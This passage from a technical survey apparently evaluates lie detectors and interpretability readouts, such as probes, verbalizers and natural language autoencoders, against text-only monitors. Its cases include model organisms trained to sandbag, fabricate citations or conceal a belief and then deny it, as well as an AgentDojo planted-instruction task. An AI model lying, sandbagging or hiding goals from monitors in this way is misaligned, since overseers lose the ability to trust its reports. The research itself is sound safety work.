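Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms and found that none had enough evidence of belief for the strong hope. The creators of three families, including AuditBench, had checked only how their models behaved. One of those teams wrote that its deliberately underperforming models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

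Three other families had somewhat better evidence. They include a model that gives hints about a secret word and a model that follows an encoded instruction but denies being able to decode it. The secret word and the decoded instruction never appeared in training, but the models could still have learned patterns of input and output without holding any belief. The best evidence was for the Gender Secret family, whose models act on a belief about the user's gender but deny having one. But an earlier model trained to treat the user as female assumed the user was male 23% of the time in new situations.

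The choice of base model may be part of the problem. Many of these organisms are built on Llama 3.3 70B, and the ordinary version of that model makes false confessions. It falsely confessed on four of 22 yes-or-no questions about its goals and training, including once to having a hidden objective. On questions about four hidden behaviors it had never learned, it falsely confessed between 17.5% and 20% of the time. The rate for Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B was at most 2.5%.

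Cooney and colleagues trained their own organisms from these two Qwen models, using seven hidden behaviors, such as fabricating citations on AI safety or deliberately failing math questions in English but not in other languages. In one combination of behavior and base model, the model would not lie consistently, which left 13 organisms. For each, they wrote a system prompt that described the behavior and told the model to reason about it openly but deny it in its replies. They collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions, had GPT-5.5 make small corrections, and fine-tuned the model on the corrected responses without the system prompt.

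To verify that the organisms held the beliefs, they discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They also gave the gender and math organisms unfamiliar tasks where the belief was relevant but not mentioned. In French, for example, "I went" is "je suis allée" for a woman and "je suis allé" for a man, so a translation can reveal which gender the model assumes. The gender organisms applied the trained gender in 60% of cases on Qwen 3.5 and 78% on Qwen 3.6. The math organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems.

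The study compared four detectors:

- A chain-of-thought judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the transcript and reasoning without the system prompt. It rates its confidence in a lie from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as a detection.
- The Apollo probe follows a 2025 design, whose published result the study also corrects. It averages a score over the tokens of the reply.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied and reads the activations at its yes-or-no answer.
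- The Unrelated Questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the lie and uses the output probabilities of the answers.

The researchers trained the last three on instructed lies and set the detectors' thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary responses. On Varied Deception, all four detectors did better on more capable models. Across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. For the judge, part of this trend may come from whether the model reasons in writing. The judge scored between 0.52 and 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which don't reason in writing, and at least 0.74 on all the others.

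The detectors that do not read the chain of thought did much worse on the trained organisms. These are the medians:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

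The judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained organisms.

The probes do less badly on AUROC. The Apollo probe still reached 0.75, but its threshold was set using ordinary responses and was wrong for these models. An auditor with some labeled examples from a similar model organism might recover part of the loss by adjusting the threshold.

To find out whether the training or the type of lie caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues gave an untrained Qwen 3.5 27B the Gender Secret instructions as a system prompt. The Apollo probe and the Unrelated Questions classifier still had balanced accuracy close to chance, so they seem to detect this type of lie poorly whether it comes from training or a prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests fine-tuning caused its drop. Fine-tuning might have made the lie harder to detect, or left some organisms without the belief that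 makes the denial a lie.

### The circularity of verifying a belief

The verification method gave the judge an advantage, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. They trained the model organisms to write down the hidden belief in their reasoning, discarded responses in which it did not appear, and then tested a judge that reads the same reasoning. The judge's score of 0.82 is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on models whose chain of thought is short or empty. The study also does not measure what a probe adds to a log without reasoning, because none of the four detectors read only the replies.

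A different verification method would bring a different bias. To label a statement as a lie, a researcher has to show that the model believes the opposite, which is itself a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that some method has detected. Confirming beliefs with an activation oracle favors detectors that read activations, while confirming them with further questions favors auditors who ask further questions. Cooney and colleagues also raise the possibility that lies detectable by one method are generally easier for other methods to detect. If so, every verified test would be easier than the task it represents.

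The math organism shows how hard it can be to settle a disagreement between a label and a detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues later trained probes that worked much better on most of these organisms, but reached an AUROC of only 0.63 on this one, even though they had kept only denials that a chain-of-thought monitor flagged as lies. They argue, partly from activation oracles, that when asked, the model may still not believe it underperforms, which would make the label wrong and the probe right. They may be right, but if a probe's failures count as evidence against the labels, those labels can't be used as an independent test of the probe. AUROC rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of the model underperforming, but anyone reading the log could also use that example as evidence that the denial is false.

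### A checklist for accepting a test set

- Write down what each label claims. "We trained this model to fabricate citations" and "this model believes that it fabricates citations" need different evidence.
- Give the cases to the strongest available text monitor, with the same logs that an evaluator would have. If it gets nearly all of them right, the set can compare costs but can't show a gain in accuracy.
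- Include true denials that resemble the false ones. Cooney's team asks the gender organisms whether they know the user's age or hair color as well as their gender.
- If the label depends on a belief, look for it across rephrased questions and new tasks, and avoid supplying it. Starting the model's reply with "The answer is" probably does no harm, but a start that contains part of the answer may change what the model believes.
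- Check whether the model takes the scenario seriously. When Smith's team told Gemini that it could stop roleplaying, it almost always dropped the personas from MASK.
- Verify the label with evidence that none of the competing detectors reads. If that isn't possible, say which detector the evidence favors.
- Run every detector on the original model, before any training, and count its false alarms and false confessions.
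- Estimate the share of wrong labels, and read some of the cases by hand. Hollinsworth's team puts the error rate in its training data at 0.74%, but the reference for that figure is another model's judgment.
- Report how many cases each filter removed, and test the detectors on the discarded borderline cases too.

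## Building the strongest comparison without internals

Even with sound labels, a weak baseline can make a readout look useful. If a probe catches 80 of 100 lies and a text monitor catches 50, the activations may contain information missing from the log. But the monitor may also have had a vague prompt, no access to the chain of thought, or no labeled examples when the probe had thousands. An experimenter has to remove these disadvantages one at a time and measure how much of the 30-point gap remains.

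### Getting more out of the outputs

A good starting point is a capable language model that reads the full transcript, including the system prompt and tool results, and rates how likely the case is to be bad. Its instructions should use the same definition of a bad case as the labels, and it should have access to anything the evaluator could look up, including the answers to trivia questions.

The same judge should then read the same cases with the chain of thought included and nothing else changed. The difference between its two scores shows how much the written reasoning helps. If a readout beats the judge only when the reasoning is missing, the readout is a substitute for a fuller log, which the developer may be able to supply.

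A probe learns from labeled examples, while a prompted monitor usually has none. The experimenter should therefore train text classifiers on the same examples as the probe. A fine-tuned language model is the stronger classifier, but the comparison should also include one based on word counts. If word counts also beat the prompted monitor, as they often did on the chain-of-thought tasks described earlier, some of the probe's lead over the monitor may come from having labels.

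Repeated sampling helps detect rare behaviors. If a model shows a behavior in a fraction q of its replies, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent replies is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For a behavior that appears in 1% of replies, 100 samples give a 63% chance and 300 give 95%. The judge still has to recognize it.

The evaluator can also ask the model directly, rephrase the question, and follow up on the answers. A fair comparison should allow this when the readout depends on a question. Many of the probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained depend on a follow-up question, and a monitor that can't use the same question has less information.

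Another technique, prefilling, is to write the first words of the model's reply and let it continue. A model that answers "No" when asked about a hidden goal might complete "Yes, my goal is" truthfully, or it might invent a goal, so the experimenter should try the same opening on a model without the hidden goal. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites work on models trained to keep secrets, in which prefilling beat the methods that read internals.

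Finally, the experimenter should compute the self-report score, which can distinguish two models that both answer "No" if one gives "Yes" a probability of 30% and the other gives it 2%.

These methods miss different cases, so the final baseline should combine them, for example with a logistic regression trained on all their scores. A readout could outperform each one separately and still add nothing to the combination.

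### Matching the resources

The interpretability method and the baseline without internals should get the same labeled examples, including any used to set an alarm threshold, and the same number of queries to the model. If one auditor reads activations on 50 prompts, the other should read the replies to those 50 prompts, or choose 50 of their own if the first auditor could choose too.

Compute budgets are harder to match, because a probe needs much less compute than a large text monitor. To test whether internals contain extra information, an experimenter should give the monitor as much compute as it can use, but to choose which detector to install, they should compare the two at equal compute. A probe can outperform the monitor at equal compute and still do worse when the monitor's compute isn't limited.

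Tuning effort also affects the comparison. Suppose researchers try 30 equally accurate probe designs, and each measured accuracy has an independent standard error of 2 percentage points. The highest-scoring design will look about 4 points more accurate than it is. Researchers should choose the probe design on data separate from the test data, and try as many text monitor prompts as probe designs.

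### Controls that locate the signal

A probe can succeed by picking up clues in the text, since activations encode the text too. To check for this, the experimenter can have a different model read the same transcripts and train the same kind of probe on that model's activations. Call the transcript T, the label Y and the second model's activations Z′. If the second model has no connection to the hidden behavior, then

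I(Y; Z′ | T) = 0,

because Z′ depends only on the text and on weights that are unrelated to the label. Anything this probe detects must have been available from the text. If it does as well as the original probe, there is no evidence that the original probe needed the tested model's internals. If it does worse, the tested model's own state may matter, or the second model may just understand the text less well. The second model should therefore be at least as capable as the first.

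If a behavior was trained in, the experimenter can also apply the readout to the model from before that training, using the same text. If both versions get the same score, the readout has not detected the training. If only the trained version triggers the readout, the training caused the difference, but it changed more than the hidden behavior. A third copy, trained on similar data without the hidden behavior, would help separate the behavior from other effects of fine-tuning.

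*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses an NLA to describe how a fine-tuned model's activations differ from the original model's. For most of the tested models that conceal a secret word, the description revealed the word. The method beat a baseline without internals at detecting emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more broadly, but it did not match the best existing techniques for comparing two models.

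### Pando

Zhong and colleagues built Pando to control for the elicitation confounder, so they decided in advance how much an auditor could learn by asking.

Each model makes yes-or-no decisions about a car purchase, a film or a possible policy violation, based on a description with ten fields. Its hidden rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of those fields. In one policy example, the model answers "yes" when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. The team trained some models to give these reasons after their answer, trained others to cite three irrelevant fields, such as the user's trust score, and did not train the rest to explain their answers. There were 20 models for each combination of topic, number of fields and type of explanation, for a total of 720.

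All the models are fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each was trained on 100,000 examples in about 1,000 formats and had to reach 95% accuracy on new cases. The rule is in the weights and never appears in the prompt, so a tool can't recover it just by reading the input.

An auditing agent, GPT-5.1, sees ten inputs with the audited model's decisions and, in most conditions, the output of one tool on those inputs. It writes a rule, which GPT-4.1 applies to 90 further inputs. Only the tool output differs between methods. In the prefilling condition, the researchers start the audited model's reply with its actual decision and the word "because", then give the agent the continuation.

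Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the ten observed decisions, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. If Best is the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach with the listed information, then

0 ≤ Best(D, V, W) − Best(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The left side holds because a predictor can always ignore the tool. The right side limits the gain according to how much information the tool adds about the decision beyond the examples and explanation, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the tool adds none, the gain is zero. Even 0.005 nats can allow a gain of up to 5 percentage points. Like the earlier results, this limit applies to ideal readers, and a real agent might gain more.

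These are the average accuracies on new inputs, in percent, from the live version of the paper:

| Method | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Prefilling | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Vote among decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
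| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching is a variant of gradient attribution that changes how the calculation passes back through the model's layers. The 90% confidence intervals extend about 2 points either way.

When explanations were faithful, prefilling did slightly better than any internal method. On their project page, Zhong and colleagues report 83.6% for prefilling and 81.4% for relevance patching. Both scores are higher than in the live paper, but the gap is almost the same. When explanations were misleading, prefilling did worse than the examples alone. The agent could have tested each explanation against the ten decisions it had, but it still named the irrelevant fields more often than chance.

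Without faithful explanations, the logit lens, sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing were never more than half a point ahead of the examples alone, while the gradient methods were ahead by roughly 3 to 5 points. That lead shrinks against a stronger baseline, the vote among decision trees, which uses neither internals nor a language model. It generates 200,000 candidate trees, discards those that conflict with the ten observed decisions, and has the rest vote. Relevance patching beat it by 2.6 points when there was no explanation and by only 0.2 when the explanation was misleading, so GPT-5.1 had evidently not extracted everything from the ten examples. The vote has an advantage, however, because it assumes that the rule is a small decision tree, and an auditor of a real model would not know the form of the rule.

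Gradients were more clearly useful for finding which fields mattered. Zhong and colleagues measure this with F1, which is high only when an agent names most of the relevant fields and few others. With no explanation, relevance patching scored 78.4%, against 68.0% for the vote and 61.6% for the examples alone. The agent often identified the right fields but not the exact thresholds, which limited its accuracy.

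The advantage also depended on how many decisions the agent could observe. With three examples, relevance patching led the examples-only agent by about 10 points when explanations were absent or misleading. The lead narrowed as the number of examples rose, so an auditor who can easily query a model many times needs gradients less.

When explanations were faithful, asking the model worked at least as well as using internal tools. No agent in the main comparison received both the explanation and a tool's output, so it doesn't establish the project page's conclusion that the tools "add nothing beyond what the model already says". The two together might have worked better. An automated search later combined prefilling with gradients, using Claude Code to try 78 variants over about 25 hours. The best variant improved on relevance patching by 1 to 2 points in accuracy, mostly within the margin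 of error, but the team did not report testing it on models with faithful explanations.

### Why most of the tools failed

To explain the difference between tools, Zhong and colleagues examined the importance scores each tool gave to five fields in 80 car-purchase models. Whether a field was part of the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in scores from relevance patching, 19% for ordinary gradients, and at most 2.3% for the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder methods. Which field was being scored accounted for nearly half the variation in the logit lens scores. A model that reads about a black BMW represents the color whether or not the color affects its decision, so a tool that detects represented information may not show which fields affect the decision.

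Pando used sparse autoencoders and circuit-tracing components trained on the original Gemma, and versions trained on the fine-tuned models might have done better. The inputs suit gradient methods, because each field corresponds to a few identifiable words. A motive for deception would be harder to assign to particular words.

Simpler methods had outperformed sparse autoencoders in earlier work. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared probes on sparse features with ordinary baselines when data were scarce, unbalanced, mislabeled or different from the training data. The sparse probes did better on some individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve overall performance. In the same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that linear probes on raw activations detected harmful intent in prompts better than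 probes on sparse features, and made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

The simpler probes in those studies also read activations, so the results are evidence against one kind of readout, not against internal access. Some researchers still use sparse features when they want something to inspect, while others have tried to do without the learned dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), whose descriptions are easier to read than a list of features. But a language model writes these descriptions, and its answer may come from its own training or from the text rather than from the activations.

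### Checking verbalizers against the text

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether verbalizers need activations. The paper uses "privileged information" to mean information that an evaluator can get from a model's internal states but not by prompting it. Earlier researchers had tested verbalizers on facts such as a country's currency. The target model read a text that mentioned the country, and the verbalizer had to name the currency from the target's activations.

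As a text-only baseline, Li and colleagues gave the text and the question directly to an ordinary copy of the same language model. They compared this baseline with two verbalizers, LIT and Patchscopes. LIT is trained to answer questions about a whole layer's activations, while Patchscopes inserts a single token's activation into a prompt and needs no training. On Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline and LIT both averaged 64% over six kinds of question, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. On Ministral 8B, the baseline averaged 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

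In a second experiment, they trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then had Llama answer from the reconstruction. When the reconstruction used the activations of every token, the answers were on average about as accurate as LIT's. A verbalizer could therefore pass these tests by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge, though the experiment doesn't prove that verbalizers work this way.

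To separate the verbalizer's knowledge from the target's, Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on facts about invented people that the verbalizer had never seen. When the facts fitted stereotypes suggested by a person's name, LIT gave the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%, and its answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the target had learned. With made-up names and made-up attributes, both verbalizers scored zero on all six attributes, although the target had learned them.

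Verbalizers can also present facts from their own training as if they came from the target. In another test, only the verbalizer had been trained on facts about the invented people. LIT still gave the "correct" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may have been right by chance, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.

The verbalizers may not be the only cause of the zero scores. The activations they read may not have contained the facts in an accessible form, and in a related test with made-up people, a linear probe was right only 18% to 38% of the time. The study also used models of about eight billion parameters. Some evidence suggests that other verbalizers can do better. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the models described in *Activation Oracles* could recover secrets that fine-tuning had put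 into a model, even though the secrets did not appear in its conversations and so could not be found by summarizing them.

### Are NLAs just summarizers?

Audrey Anurin's *Natural language autoencoders are summarizers, but do they have to be?* (2026) raises the same concern about NLAs. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Anurin found that the released NLAs mostly summarize their input and rely heavily on invented quotations from it. She also gave one model's descriptions to another model's reconstructor. The reconstructor could still use them, but it lost accuracy equivalent to roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Much of what the descriptions convey is therefore not specific to the model they describe. Reinforcement learning made reconstruction more accurate, but the descriptions' success at revealing planted behaviors fell or fluctuated.

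Their training makes natural language autoencoders (NLAs) likely to produce summaries. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that both parts of an NLA start by learning from Claude's summaries of the preceding text. Kevin Denamganaï ran a common test of NLA descriptions, checking whether a description fitted its own activation better than descriptions of other conversations did. It did in all 320 comparisons, but a good summary of the conversation could achieve the same result.

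*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a text-only control for a natural language autoencoder (NLA) that reads activations from 12 consecutive tokens and tries to reconstruct the last one. The NLA accounted for about 0.8 of the variance in the activations. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reached 0.64. The remaining gap is not necessarily privileged information, because an activation also depends on earlier text that the control did not receive. This NLA copied 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text on average, compared with 2.8 for the usual design, so it may rely on quotation more than most NLAs do. Based on its other evaluations, the paper does not treat this as a major problem at present.

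A summary may still help someone predict what a model will do. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that NLA training makes descriptions more useful for prediction, though it also adds more unsupported details. To show a gain from internals, the descriptions would have to improve on predictions made from the full text alone.

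Li and colleagues suggest a test that would be harder to pass by summarizing. An experimenter would choose inputs on which the target and the verbalizer give different answers when run separately, then give the verbalizer the target's activations. If the verbalizer's answer changes to match the target's, that is evidence that it is using the target's knowledge rather than its own.

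## Measuring how much a readout adds

Hewitt and colleagues' work on conditional probing shows that the signal a probe adds to a strong baseline, such as a text monitor, depends on whether the two catch the same cases. Comparing their scores on the same labeled transcripts can help a developer choose which detector to keep if there is room for only one, but it doesn't measure how much the probe adds.

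### Counting the overlap

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 transcripts, 100 are bad. An evaluator sets a text monitor and a probe so that each falsely flags 1% of the 9,900 good transcripts, or 99 of them. At these settings, the text monitor catches 70 of the bad transcripts and the probe catches 65.

If a text monitor catches 70 bad cases and a probe catches 65, the number the probe adds depends on how many cases both catch. If they share 60, the probe adds only five, for a combined total of 75. If they share 45, it adds 20, for a combined total of 90. Comparing their separate totals would not reveal this difference, since they are the same in both scenarios.

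Combining the two detectors' alarms also increases the number of false alarms. If the detectors never flag the same good transcript, an evaluator who investigates every alarm will investigate 198 false ones, a false positive rate of 2%. The text monitor alone would also catch more bad cases if the evaluator allowed it the same rate. Suppose it would then catch 78.

| Detector | False alarms | Caught if they share 60 | Caught if they share 45 |
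|---|---|---|---|
| Text monitor at 1% | 99 | 70 | 70 |
| Text monitor at 2% | 198 | 78 | 78 |
| Either detector | 198 | 75 | 90 |

If the probe and the text monitor catch 60 of the same cases, the evaluator would do better to drop the probe and loosen the text monitor. If they share only 45, the probe adds 12 cases with no extra false alarms. If both detectors raised false alarms on the same 40 transcripts, together they would raise false alarms on 158 transcripts, and the fair comparison would be the text monitor alone at a 1.6% false-alarm rate.

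Both patterns appear in real data. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) compared monitors that read visible text, monitors that read activations, and combinations of the two. One task was to recognize high-stakes requests in a dataset from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025). With thresholds meant to keep false positives below 10%, the text monitor caught 66.6% of these requests, the activation monitor 64.6% and the combination 74.2%. Adding the weaker activation monitor to the text monitor thus raised the detection rate by almost 8 percentage points, although the 95% interval runs from −2 to 22. The combination also falsely flagged only 2.3% of ordinary requests, compared with 5.0% for the text monitor. But this text monitor used only the wording of the request, and a language model might have matched the combination.

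Gao also used AgentDojo, a test in which an agent reads a tool result containing a planted malicious instruction and the monitor has to predict whether the agent will carry it out. The activation monitor had a slightly higher AUROC than the text monitor, 0.80 to 0.79, but at the 10% setting the combination caught the same 22 of 38 bad cases as the text monitor.

An evaluator can also flag a case only when both detectors flag it, which removes any false alarms they don't share. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tried this on a small grammatical task, using a monitor built from sparse autoencoder features and a hand-written rule. The feature monitor raised some false alarms. Requiring both detectors to agree removed them all and still caught every true case. This improved on the feature monitor but not on the baseline rule, which was already perfect by itself. The rule never raised a false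 alarm, and it must have caught every true case for the combination to do so.

### Testing the cases where they disagree

Suppose the detectors share 45 catches, and compare the pooled alarms with the text monitor at 2%. Both catch 73 of the bad cases and both miss five. The pool alone catches 17, and the text monitor alone catches five. McNemar's test uses only these 22 disagreements. If neither method were better, each disagreement would be a fair coin toss, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 17 to 5, in either direction, would be

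p = 2 × [C(22,0) + C(22,1) + … + C(22,5)] / 2²² ≈ 0.017,

where C(22,k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from 22.

The power of this test depends on the number of disagreements, however many transcripts the evaluator collects. If there are only five disagreements and all favor the combination, p is 0.06. At least six disagreements are needed for p to fall below 0.05.

Both methods also need to score the same cases. On one set of agent runs, Hollinsworth and colleagues saved money by having most text monitors score only every fourth step and the last one, while the probes scored every step, so they made a separate comparison on the shared steps. Some commercial models refused to score certain steps, and the team counted each refusal as the highest suspicion score. That makes sense if a refusal sends the step to a human reviewer, but it can create catches and false alarms that reflect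 the model provider's content filter. An experimenter should choose a rule for refusals before seeing the labels and check whether the result holds under a different rule.

### Regression with and without the readout

An alarm reduces a score to yes or no. To use the full scores, an experimenter can fit two logistic regressions to the probability p that a transcript is bad, where t is the text monitor's score and r is the readout's:

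log[p/(1 − p)] = a + b·t

log[p/(1 − p)] = a + b·t + c·r.

Statisticians call these models nested, because the second becomes the first when c is zero. The log-likelihood ℓ of each model is the sum, over all cases, of the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true label. The second model always fits at least as well as the first, and the likelihood-ratio test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. If the readout adds nothing, 2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time.

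Suppose the readout raises the log-likelihood from −300 to −290 on the 10,000 transcripts. The statistic is 20, and a value that large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. Yet the readout removes only about 3% of the uncertainty that the text score left. A large test set can make a negligible gain highly significant, so the experimenter has to report the size of the gain as well. The average gain in log-likelihood on new cases estimates the conditional usable information defined earlier.

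Two mistakes can make a useless readout look significant. The first is to model the relation between the text score t and the log-odds as a straight line when it is curved, because a readout that merely tracks t may then pick up the curvature. The model should therefore allow for a curve, for instance by splitting t into several bins. The second is to train the probe on the same cases that the regression uses, which makes the probe's scores look more reliable than they are. Gao avoids this by fitting the combination to predictions on cases that each base model did not train on.

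### What biomarker research learned

Medical researchers have argued over this problem for years. They want to know whether a new biomarker, such as a protein in the blood, improves predictions of heart disease that already use age, blood pressure and cholesterol. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, noticed that researchers often tested this twice and got conflicting answers. One team found that body mass index helped predict high-grade prostate cancer in a regression (p = 0.001), but that the rise in AUROC, from 0.718 to 0.725, was not significant (p = 0.6).

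Vickers and colleagues simulated the likelihood-ratio test and DeLong's test, the usual test of AUROC. When the new marker was useless, the likelihood-ratio test gave a false positive about 5% of the time, as intended, and DeLong's test did so less than 1% of the time. But in one setting with a useful marker, DeLong's test detected it in 10% of trials, compared with 60% for the likelihood-ratio test.

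Pepe, Kerr and colleagues (2012) proved in *Testing for improvement in prediction model performance* that the two tests address the same hypothesis. The best possible combination of the marker and the old predictors has a higher AUROC than the best possible combination of the old predictors alone if the true risk of disease depends on the marker after accounting for the old predictors, and the same AUROC if it doesn't. Pepe and colleagues recommend testing the marker once, in the regression, and then estimating how much it improves performance.

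Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, replied that Vickers's team had misused DeLong's test. The test is designed to compare two fixed models on fresh data, but the team had fitted and compared its models on the same simulated patients. When used as designed, the test had an error rate close to 5%. The likelihood-ratio test, in turn, gave too many false positives in small samples. With 16 predictors, 30 sick patients and 60 healthy ones, it gave a positive result for a useless marker in 10% of trials.

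Evaluators of AI systems can usually avoid this dispute by fixing both the text monitor and its combination with the readout before they look at the test data. DeLong's test is then valid, and it measures how the fitted combination performs. The theorem from Pepe and colleagues compares ideal models, so it doesn't cover the possibility that a combination fitted to limited data can get worse when a useless input is added.

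### What AUROC hides

Even a valid test of AUROC may measure the wrong thing, because a large difference between detectors at low false-positive rates barely changes AUROC. Suppose two detectors catch the same share of bad cases at every false-positive rate above 1%, but below 1% one catches 90% and the other 40%. Their AUROCs differ by only 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, which a reader could easily overlook.

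AUROC and recall can move in opposite directions. In an experiment on predicting refusals, Gao retrained an activation monitor to do well at low false-positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its false alarms fell. The experiment doesn't show that this retraining reliably improves monitors, because Gao had already seen the test results and a similar attempt at the 5% setting lowered recall from 71.9% to 57.4%. It does show that choosing a monitor by AUROC can mean choosing one with lower recall and more false alarms at a given setting. One of the AgentDojo monitors had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts but caught none of the 38 bad cases at the 5% setting.

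### A popular measure that rewards noise

Medical researchers also worried that AUROC was too insensitive, and Pencina (2007) introduced two measures to supplement it. The better known is the net reclassification index, or NRI, which counts how often a new model moves patients into a higher or lower risk category. A later version drops the categories and counts every movement, however small:

NRI = 2 × [P(risk goes up | bad case) − P(risk goes up | good case)].

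The NRI can be high even when the new probabilities are just exaggerated versions of the old ones. For example, an evaluator could take the text monitor's probabilities and, without any new information, raise each one that was already above 1% and lower each one that was below. If 90% of bad cases and 20% of good cases started above 1%, the NRI would be 2 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 1.4, out of a maximum of 2. The order of the cases, and therefore the AUROC, could stay the same.

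Real analyses can go wrong in a similar way. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2015), in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)*, found that the NRI is likely to be positive for a marker with no predictive information, even on a large independent test set. Pepe and Janes (2013), in *Net Reclassification Index*, give an example with 9,581 new cases in which extra markers lowered the AUROC by 0.012, yet the NRI was 0.129 (p < 0.001). According to *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers*, both the NRI and Pencina's other measure, the integrated discrimination improvement, can give a better score to a badly calibrated model than to the one that generated the data.

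Cook (2018), in *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*, describes an alternative called net benefit, which weighs catches against false alarms. If an evaluator would accept up to w false alarms to catch one more bad case, then, counted in caught cases,

net benefit = bad cases caught − false alarms / w.

With w = 10, the text monitor in the opening example has a net benefit of 60.1 at the 1% setting and 58.2 at the 2% setting. Adding the probe gives a combined net benefit of 55.2 if the detectors share 60 catches and 70.2 if they share 45. To calculate net benefit, the evaluator must state how much weight a false alarm gets, which isn't required for recall or AUROC.

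Cook also warns against measuring improvement only among patients whom the old model placed at intermediate risk, because the NRI in that group can be large and significant even for a useless marker. Some monitoring systems handle a similar middle group separately. The high-stakes dataset paper proposes a system in which a probe sends middling cases to a text classifier and the two scores are averaged. An evaluator should judge the whole system on all the cases, including those the probe never passes on.

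### Thresholds, intervals and rare cases

Setting a detector's 1% threshold on the test cases gives it a setting that no operator could have known in advance. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this for some of their comparisons of probes and monitors on agents. The ranking may still hold because both kinds of detector get the same advantage, but the recall figures assume a perfectly chosen threshold.

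Setting the threshold on separate data takes more good cases than one might expect. Suppose the experimenter uses the highest score among m independent good cases. The true false-positive rate exceeds α only if all m scores fall below the top α of the distribution, which has probability (1 − α)^m. To keep that probability at 5% or less, the experimenter needs

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α).

Gao calculates that 59 good cases are needed for a 5% false-positive rate. The same formula gives 299 for a 1% rate. Gao's test with a web-browsing agent had only 23 good cases, so the monitors abstained, and Gao did not count their lack of false alarms as a success.

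Even with enough cases to set a threshold, the false-positive rate can exceed its target if conditions change. On AgentDojo, Gao used 100 benign cases to choose an activation threshold that should have kept false positives below 10%. It produced 14 false alarms on 75 test cases, or 18.7%. If the two sets had come from the same distribution, the chance of at least 14 false alarms would have been about 0.2%.

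The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per step, per attempt or per task. If an agent makes ten attempts at a task and the monitor has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The experimenter has to choose the unit that best reflects the reviewer's workload and calibrate the monitor for that unit.

Transcripts from the same scenario resemble each other, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too narrow. If 100 bad cases include ten from each of ten scenarios, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 18 independent cases. The usual remedy is to draw whole scenarios at random with replacement, keep every transcript in each one, and compute the difference between the combination and the text monitor. After thousands of repetitions,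 the middle 95% of the differences gives the 95% confidence interval. Gao used 5,000 repetitions and, for the high-stakes requests, resampled medical specialties. Even this method is unreliable with very few scenarios.

Bad cases are usually scarce, which makes recall hard to measure precisely. A recall of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points when measured on 100 independent bad cases, and about 20 points when measured on only 20. Adding more bad cases to the test doesn't distort recall or the false-positive rate if the added cases are as hard to catch as natural ones. But it inflates the share of alarms that are real, because that share depends on how common bad cases are.

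### Giving the readout to the monitor

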